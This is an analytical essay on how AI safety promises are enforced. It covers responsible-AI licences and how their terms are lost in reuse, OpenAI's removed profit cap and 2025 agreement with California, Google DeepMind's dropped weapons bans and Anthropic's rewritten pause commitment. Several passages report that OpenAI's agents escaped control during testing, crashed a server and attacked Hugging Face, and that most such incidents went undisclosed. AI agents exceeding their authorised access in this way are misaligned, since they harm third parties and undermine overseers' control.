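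The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) asked in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* whether the reusable version of the licence was meant to stop unethical uses or mainly to express concern about them.

A safety group may also worry that its research will be used to make AI more capable, which the standard terms do not address. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds of restriction, none of which is about AI capabilities. Most of the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and some cover medicine or weapons. A group worried about capabilities would have to write its own clause, and "do not use this to advance AI capabilities" is far harder to apply than a ban on sterile seeds.

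### Many developers adopted the licences, but the terms often disappear

Adoption was fast at first. McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. RAIL licences rose from 1% of licensed models in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, when 41,700 models had one. Some of this growth was obligatory, since anyone who modifies a RAIL model is supposed to keep its restrictions. Image generators were the most common type of model with a RAIL licence, following the popular model Stable Diffusion.

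The share of models with restrictions on use then fell. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found such restrictions in 12.1% of licensed models, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The number of restricted models had grown to nearly 80,000, but the number of unrestricted models had grown much faster. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had an acceptable-use policy and 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, which allows almost any use.

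Some developers have dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 without any. Ai2 removed use restrictions from Dolma, a training dataset, which allowed it to release its Olmo models under an open-source licence. A developer can't easily withdraw permissions it has already given, but it can release its next model on any terms it likes.

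Several teams have tracked what happens to the terms as people reuse models:

| Study | What it followed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* | 1.86 million models | Modified versions tend to have looser licences than their originals |
| *From Hugging Face to GitHub* | Models used in about 136,000 software projects | 0.4% of uses kept the AI-specific licence |
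| *Don't Trust the Label* | 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application | 4.2% of steps from model to application kept it |

Google's terms for its Gemma models require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the original agreement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that when developers changed the licence, they most often switched to one with no such restrictions.

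The largest loss of licence terms comes when someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that 35.5% of the links between models and applications broke the model's licence terms. Most of these conflicts looked like carelessness, because the developers could have fixed 86.4% of them by choosing a different licence for their own software. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different sample and looked at applications that use StarCoder, a code-writing model with restrictions similar to BLOOM's. Of the 321 applications that had a recognised licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

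These figures measure how applications are labelled, and a label doesn't show whether an application is used to harass people. A missing label may not always be a breach, because many of the applications may contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where users can still find the original licence. But the restrictions can't deter people who never see them, and most of the applications don't seem to mention them.

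### What critics say, and what defenders answer

The most fundamental limit of these licences is that copyright doesn't cover ideas. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) explains that copyright can protect the code that trains a model but not the mathematical method behind it. RLHF spread through published papers, so anyone could write their own version, and a licence on the original code would hardly have slowed them down. Defenders can answer that a finished model is often worth far more than the idea, because training another is expensive. That is a good argument for licensing large models, but it doesn't help a group that mainly publishes papers.

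Even a finished model may be hard to protect. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that these numbers and the model's outputs are probably not subject to copyright, at least in the United States. If so, a licence for them must rely mostly on contract law. A contract doesn't bind someone who gets the model or its outputs from a third party, and some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. The question is still open, and as a hedge, BLOOM's licence is written as an agreement that covers both copyright and patents. A developer can also make people accept the terms before they download the model, which at least creates a contract with the first recipient.

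Violations of responsible AI licences are also hard to detect. Software can often detect whether a program contains a certain model, but not whether someone is using the model to harass people. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, called the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" in 2025. They hope for hidden marks that identify a model or its outputs, and for public channels where people can report abuse. Broad can detect violations more easily, because a company has to sell its seeds openly to make money from them.

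If a user breaks the terms, someone has to sue to enforce them. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had done so, although people had openly used image generators to make fake sexual pictures of real people. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered this, but under public law. Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers haven't sued because their legal case is weak. They don't think cost is the reason, because the largest developers can afford lawyers, and lawyers might take the worst cases for free. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses, partly because private terms can also discourage honest research and block competitors.

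McDuff and colleagues anticipated this objection in their 2024 paper, arguing that legislation is slow and AI changes quickly. A general law also can't easily account for one model's weaknesses. For example, a translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer is the first to know this. This is a reason to have licences as well as laws, but it doesn't make the licences easier to enforce.

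An invented example shows how much detection and lawsuits matter. Suppose a company would gain $1 million by breaking a restriction, and a court would make it pay $5 million. If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing the breach and a 20% chance of then suing, the company's expected payment is 0.05 × 0.2 × $5 million = $50,000, so breaking the restriction is very profitable. If the developer knows its customer and can inspect how the customer uses the model, it might have a 60% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of then suing. The expected payment is then $2.4 million, which is more than the company would gain. This calculation leaves out companies that obey licences simply because their lawyers tell them to, and they may be the main ones that a public licence restrains.

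Finally, restrictions on use conflict with what many programmers mean by open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against any field of activity, so a licence that bans surveillance or weapons doesn't count as open source. Developers create confusion when they combine a permissive licence with separate restrictions on use. Chae and colleagues point to Alibaba, which releases most of its Qwen models under a permissive licence but also publishes a usage policy that the model pages don't mention. They think the permissive licence would often override such a policy.

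The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, went further in April 2026 and called RAIL licences unethical. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it objected that these licences give developers power over users without requiring developers to release the training data and code that users need to control their own computing. It prefers licences that keep modified versions free, and suggests giving the copyrights to organisations with the money to enforce them. A small safety group could transfer its copyrights in this way even if it rejects the foundation's other views.

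Supporters of RAIL use "open" more loosely. According to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the word means free access and freedom to redistribute, as long as the restrictions stay attached. McDuff and colleagues add that a worried developer who can't afford lawyers often has to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and withholding it. Even a badly enforced licence gives the public access to a model if the developer would otherwise release nothing. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the licence adds a little protection but makes the model harder to combine with other open software.

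### Which outputs can carry a condition

| Output | What the owner can restrict | How someone could avoid the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copying and adapting it | Write new code that does the same thing |
| Model weights | Use by people who agreed to the terms; copyright is uncertain | Get a copy from someone else, or train another model |
| Datasets | Copying original material, such as test questions; access, by contract | Collect the same facts again |
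| Patented methods | Making, using or selling the invention | Use another method, or work where the patent doesn't apply |
| Papers | Copying the text | Read the paper and use its findings |

Of these tools, only a patent can stop a developer from using a method it worked out independently. In principle, a safety group could patent a risky technique, such as a way of training models on their own internals, and then refuse to license it for frontier models. But the patent would make the method public, and US courts often reject patents on mathematical methods. A developer could also use the technique in a private training run, and the group would probably never find out. The patent could also hinder researchers who wanted to study the danger, unless the group let them use the technique for free, as Broad does for non-profit laboratories.

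A contract with a few known customers is a more practical choice for a group that sells tools. The contract can specify the forbidden use, give the group a right to inspect, and require the customer to pass the terms on to anyone it shares the tool with. If the group hosts the tool itself, as Goodfire did with Ember, it can cut off a customer without first winning a lawsuit.

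## OpenAI: a founding limit on profit that was removed

The Broad Institute's licences bind its buyers but leave Broad free to change its mind, whereas OpenAI tried to bind itself. Its founders announced in 2015 that it would be a non-profit whose research did not have to earn money, and in 2019 they capped investors' returns. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had removed the cap and dropped the phrase about financial returns from its tax filings. The non-profit still controls the business, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

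### The promises of 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's founders wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2015) also said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its funders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion. The certificate of incorporation was stricter than the announcement. It ruled out private gain for any person and "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to safe AI research, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

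In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. This is a limit on use, but it is much too vague to check. More unusually, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. By AGI, it meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also warned that it would need "substantial resources".

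A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It announced several protections for the mission:

- Investors and employees could receive only a capped return, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit.
- They all signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.
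- Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a stake, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

In the same post, OpenAI reserved the right to change the arrangement "as the world changes". It also said it was focused on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe AGI. Within three years it was selling GPT-3. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, had told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license a technology if doing so went against its mission, which left OpenAI to judge every sale itself.

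### What the profit cap limited

The cap limited investors' returns. A first-round investor could receive up to 100 times its investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion.

The Conversation applies the 100-fold cap to Microsoft, which initially invested $1 billion. But Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated these caps one by one, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. With a cap of nine times the investment, $1 billion could return at most $9 billion.

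Critics thought the first cap was too high to matter. TechCrunch wrote in 2019 that people were understandably worried that the structure was "limited" in name only. A cap of 100 times the investment doesn't reduce the return of an investor whose stake grows 20-fold, so the critics would have been right about almost any start-up. But OpenAI had designed the cap for a company that might build AGI and become worth more than any company before it.

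That began to look less far-fetched. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when Musk's case ended in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Ignoring dilution from later share issues, any investment made when OpenAI was worth less than about $8.5 billion would have exceeded a 100-fold cap by then. The cap cost investors nothing while OpenAI was small, and OpenAI removed it at about the time it would have started to cost them a lot.

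### How investors made its removal a condition

The non-profit's control had its hardest test in November 2023, when its board fired Altman, the chief executive, apparently in part over safety. About 700 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of a Harvard paper, argues that the directors nearly wiped out the company and achieved the opposite of their mission. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could quit, and many of them had a financial stake in the company.

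The Conversation reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became more conventional, with ordinary shares and no caps on profit. Investors had accepted the caps for five years.

Altman was also planning to end the non-profit's control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a coalition of critics asked the attorneys general to stop this. They pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that these safeguards were important, and asked why the safeguards had become obstacles a year later. In 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control and added, "That will not change."

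### What the attorneys general secured in October 2025

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to object. It turned its business into a PBC called OpenAI Group. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft kept 27%. In return for not objecting, California obtained a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main terms are these:

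- The Foundation holds special "Class N" shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
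- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, so The Conversation is mistaken in describing it as having given up nearly three-quarters of its control because it owns only about a quarter of the shares. The real weakness is the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. If the Foundation's board decides by a majority of all its members, it needs six votes to overrule the company, and at least four must come from directors who sit on both boards. One of the two directors who sit only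 on the Foundation's board is Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF. He joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second such director.

The notice rule warns California of a change but doesn't let the state veto it. To stop a change, the attorney general would probably have to go to court within three weeks. The rule also covers only changes to legal documents, ownership or addresses. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not require notice, because it involved no such change. In the abstract of a paper, reproduced by LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt similarly complains that the structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

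The cap was the largest loss. Suppose, to use invented figures, that investors and staff were entitled to the first $500 billion of OpenAI's value and the non-profit to everything above that. If OpenAI were worth $600 billion, the non-profit would get $100 billion under the cap and $156 billion with 26% of the shares. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, it would get $4.5 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion with the shares. The two arrangements are equal at about $676 billion. The Foundation therefore gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which was the outcome the cap was designed for, in exchange for a more certain fortune that it could start spending sooner.

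The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's value reaches a certain level, but OpenAI has not published how many shares. According to Transformer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the Foundation with more than half the company. California's regulators set a precedent for a majority stake in 1992, when the health insurer Health Net stopped being a non-profit and they required 80% of its equity to go to a charitable foundation.

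In 2019, the company was also obliged to put its duty to the Charter first in everything it did. The mission now overrides profit only on "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. They may well not cover decisions about whom to sell to.

### Whether the limits had to go

OpenAI's case for change rests on the cost of computing. A safety group without frontier models can write papers about AGI but has little influence over how anyone builds it. Donors announced $1 billion in 2015, and Musk, one of the most prominent, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft alone had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. Lawyers for OpenAI argued at Musk's trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported.

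This is a strong argument for taking investors' money in 2019 but a weaker one for removing the cap, because OpenAI raised all of Microsoft's $13 billion while the caps were in force. But the sums kept growing, and two months after the restructuring, the Japanese company SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. Altman also said that OpenAI would probably have to sell shares to the public, which would be hard with a separately negotiated cap for each investor.

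The reply is that the promises had already brought in people and money that OpenAI could not give back. The 2015 announcement appealed to researchers, who could have worked for a large technology company instead. After describing OpenAI's freedom from financial obligations, it added, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." Musk's lawyer compared the result to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal.

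OpenAI can answer that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now owns a quarter of the company. That stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. But its chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company does the research. People who gave money or took a job in 2015 were supporting a laboratory that did not need to make a profit, which is different from a large charity that owns shares in a laboratory that does, even if the charity does a lot of good.

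Employees who stayed held stakes in the company and gained when OpenAI removed the profit caps, so they were unlikely to defend them. Donors, by contrast, received no shares. The need for capital may justify changing a promise of this kind, but it does not determine what the charity should receive in return. OpenAI could have decided in 2019 who would set that compensation.

### "Safely" and the tax filings

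American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax form. In its forms for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to help build safe AI and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", according to Fortune (2026). The programmer Simon Willison compared the forms and found that OpenAI dropped the part about sharing in 2018. In 2022 and 2023 it gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, filed in late 2025, reads "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

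A scholar of non-profit accountability, writing for The Conversation, took this as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit above safety, and argued that holding the directors to account for safety would now be harder. OpenAI's website, however, explains the mission by describing the work as advancing "capability, safety, and positive impact" together.

The new wording is almost the same as a sentence OpenAI used in March 2019, but the earlier sentence was followed by "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The missing word probably makes little legal difference, because a charity's legal purpose comes from its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI agreed not to change in the restructuring, and the agreement with California mentions safety repeatedly. The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" deserved more attention. OpenAI could hardly keep describing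 itself that way when it had $6.6 billion that would become debt if the company did not convert.

### Musk's suit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He asked for as much as $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. OpenAI replied that he had attached no conditions to his donations and was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

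On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, a nine-person jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury's role was only advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and said substantial evidence supported it. The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, so nobody ruled on it. Musk said he would appeal, but there appears to have been no decision on an appeal.

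Donors usually can't sue over a charity's purpose, so Musk did well to get a trial. The time limit on suing would have been a problem for any donor, because OpenAI moved away from its founding promises in steps over about ten years, and most of the steps looked defensible at the time. A donor who sued over the 2019 cap would have faced a company that was still under non-profit control and had promised to put its mission first, while one who waited until the change was obvious would have been told they were years too late. Few donors could have afforded such a case anyway.

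### What an attorney general can do

The attorneys general had much more power than Musk, and it was greatest while OpenAI needed something from them. They used it to keep the non-profit in control, but not to save the profit cap.

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its programme of outside assessors, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he accused OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. These claims did not depend on the founding promises. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

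OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law. Press accounts mention no claim under the 2025 agreement. The case matters to groups without charitable status because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law against any business whose public statements about safety are misleading.

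The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, although it could count them differently. Bonta has also asked for court orders to change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged violations, either of which could cost the company far more.

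### Which safeguards have teeth

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Maroussia Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is an ordinary company, OpenAI is a public benefit corporation (PBC) under a non-profit, and Anthropic is a PBC with a trust that has a role in choosing its directors. If legal structure had a strong effect, Google should behave noticeably worse than the other two. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of money.

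The three companies in her comparison may behave alike because they compete with one another, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a small research group that doesn't compete with them. OpenAI's history allows a closer test because different parties were responsible for enforcing its various safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | The non-profit's board; attorneys general | OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
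| Non-profit control | Attorneys general | OpenAI planned to end it, then kept it |
| Promise to stop and help a rival | The same boards that would lose by it | Still in the Charter, never used |
| Power to halt releases | The Foundation's safety committee | Two formal requests for delay |
| Mission-only rule on safety | The Foundation; California, in court | In dispute since the Hugging Face attack |

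Lévesque's conclusion fits the profit cap well but the safety committee less well. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked for a delay and had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not resisted. Nobody has published which models were delayed or for how long. A delay also costs OpenAI much less than a cap on profits, so the committee has not yet shown that it could stop something the company badly wanted to do.

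The mission-only rule has a worse record. It governs what directors may consider, so it does little when a decision never reaches them. Not For Private Gain's review describes how OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026 and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, shortly before the attack. It is not known whether anyone told the safety committee. Its members are part-time, and the Foundation does not appear to have any staff to help them oversee the company.

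OpenAI has also made weaker safety commitments when it can be fined for breaking them. In May 2026 it published a second safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits a commitment in OpenAI's older, voluntary one to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capabilities. Both frameworks remain in force, but California can fine OpenAI only for breaking the new one.

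A stock market listing would again change who could enforce OpenAI's commitments. Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of her report, predicts that a listing will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but will also bring shareholder activism and stricter disclosure duties under securities law. Investors could then sue if OpenAI hid an incident that later hurt the share price, though they would have no reason to sue over a broken promise that had made them money.

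In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a public listing (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026), but it has since postponed the listing. Jesse Fried of Harvard told Fortune (2026) that if the structure lowers the price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. California could refuse or ask for something in return, such as a Foundation board that shares no directors with the company.

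## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: limits tested by governments and competitors

Investors pushed OpenAI to remove its profit cap. At Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the pressure on founding promises came mostly from competitors and the US military. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Both develop frontier AI, but their founders feared what it might do and promised limits on how they would build it or who could use it. In February 2025, Google withdrew its published bans on AI for weapons and surveillance. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally. Three days later, it let a Pentagon deadline pass rather than drop two limits on military use, and the US government tried to cut it off from federal work.

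### DeepMind's terms of sale

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the acquisition agreement barred any use of the company's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Press reports at the time said that the founders had also insisted on an ethics board. Google did not announce the board's members, and the agreement does not appear to be public.

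This limit was very broad, but it is hard to see who could have enforced it. The parties to the sale were Google, which would gain from breaking the limit, and DeepMind's former owners, whom Google had already paid. The founders among them now worked for Google.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a stronger safeguard, a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined Google DeepMind now builds Gemini, Google's main AI model.

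The merger made the 2014 term much harder to keep. The term originally covered a research laboratory with hardly any products. If it still applied after 2023, it would have barred every army and intelligence agency from using Google's most important AI model. OpenAI's profit cap was similarly easy to keep until the company became valuable.

### Google's principles of 2018 and 2025

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew it and published a set of AI Principles. According to Turner, these ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill targets without a person in control.

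The principles were narrower than the 2014 term. Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. A tool that plans supply routes helps an army fight, but injuring people is not its main purpose.

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, announced new principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should win, and that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They also noted that since 2018 AI had grown from a specialist research subject into a technology used by huge numbers of people. The new principles promise appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

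These are reasons for working with democratic governments, but they don't show that Google had to drop the bans altogether. It could have kept a ban on weapons that kill without human control and still taken on most military work. Google was able to drop the bans without approval from anyone outside the company.

### Turner's resignation and Google's reply

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, tried to stop Google from agreeing. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to Hassabis. According to Turner, fairly junior staff reviewed it and the senior policy staff never got back to him. In April about 600 employees, roughly 0.3% of Google's staff, signed a petition against classified work.

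Google signed anyway. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that Google's contract includes a statement that its system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the contract gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

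Turner resigned in June. In a 15 July post, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner accused powerful people and institutions of failing to keep their ethical promises under pressure. Another employee, research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned over military contracts in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

Google told Business Insider that it had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's Romanian news report *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. In May, Google had said it still supported the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Neither statement addresses Turner's complaint about Hassabis, who said after announcing the new principles that "nothing's changed about our principles".

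Turner's claim that Google broke its commitments is strongest for the 2014 sale. Classified work for the Pentagon is plainly military, so it would breach the sale term that Hassabis described unless the parties had changed or ended it. Google does not appear to have said whether they did. Whether DeepMind has broken its 2018 pledge depends on what the Pentagon does with the models, which Google would struggle to find out because the work is classified. The Pentagon deal did not break the bans in Google's AI Principles, because Google had withdrawn them more than a year earlier, although people who joined Google because of the bans had reason to feel let down.

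### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Critics worried that another company building such models would speed up the race, and many people came to believe that Anthropic had promised not to speed it up.

Its published position was weaker than that. In a 2023 essay on its core views about safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on AI capabilities because it did not wish to speed up progress in them. It also said that it had held back the first version of its model, Claude, until the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Within weeks TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it would build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said that the model beat its competitors on most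 common tests.

Some people felt misled. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late 2022 left him with the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Anthropic does not appear to have published any such promise, so both accounts may be accurate. People who relied on what they heard in private had nothing to hold the company to, and a company's statement of what it wishes does not specify what would count as breaking it.

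### The promise to pause

Anthropic wrote its promise to pause into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) described the first version, dated 19 September 2023, as a "public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time". That version consisted of if-then commitments, such as stricter safeguards for any model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable promise was to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' capabilities. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still referred to "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

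Anthropic rewrote the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list contains the most demanding safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The company had found it surprisingly hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any one company to put in place alone. Anthropic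 cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Its central argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

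An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to this year's risk of catastrophe, and models from four rivals would add 2 points each, for a total of 9. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals don't change course, the total falls to 8. The pause does harm only if it adds more than a quarter of a point to the risk from each rival, perhaps because they no longer feel pressure to match Anthropic's safeguards. With eight rivals, it would do harm if it added more than an eighth of a point each, so a one-sided pause is worth less when there are more rivals.

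But a pause could also make rivals safer. If rivals are rushing partly to keep up with Anthropic, a pause might take a quarter of a point off each of the four, and the total would fall to 7. Anthropic's argument depends on the harmful effect on rivals being larger, but the company does not appear to have published an estimate of either effect.

### What replaced it, and what critics said

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then match their safety, and delay until it does.

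Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which may well be the most likely case. The second promise is also easy to escape, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of being able to make the argument, all five could make it only about a third of the time.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the company's board approves them after consulting the trust that helps choose its directors. The company could therefore rewrite the promise without anyone else's consent. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and has given the trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, keeps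 the same reasoning about competition.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In the commenter's view, a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

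Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had warned that it might weaken the commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, as its defenders can point out, but a reader of the phrase "public commitment not to train or deploy" would have expected a firmer promise. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change and explained it at length. It could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. It also said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had not yet arisen.

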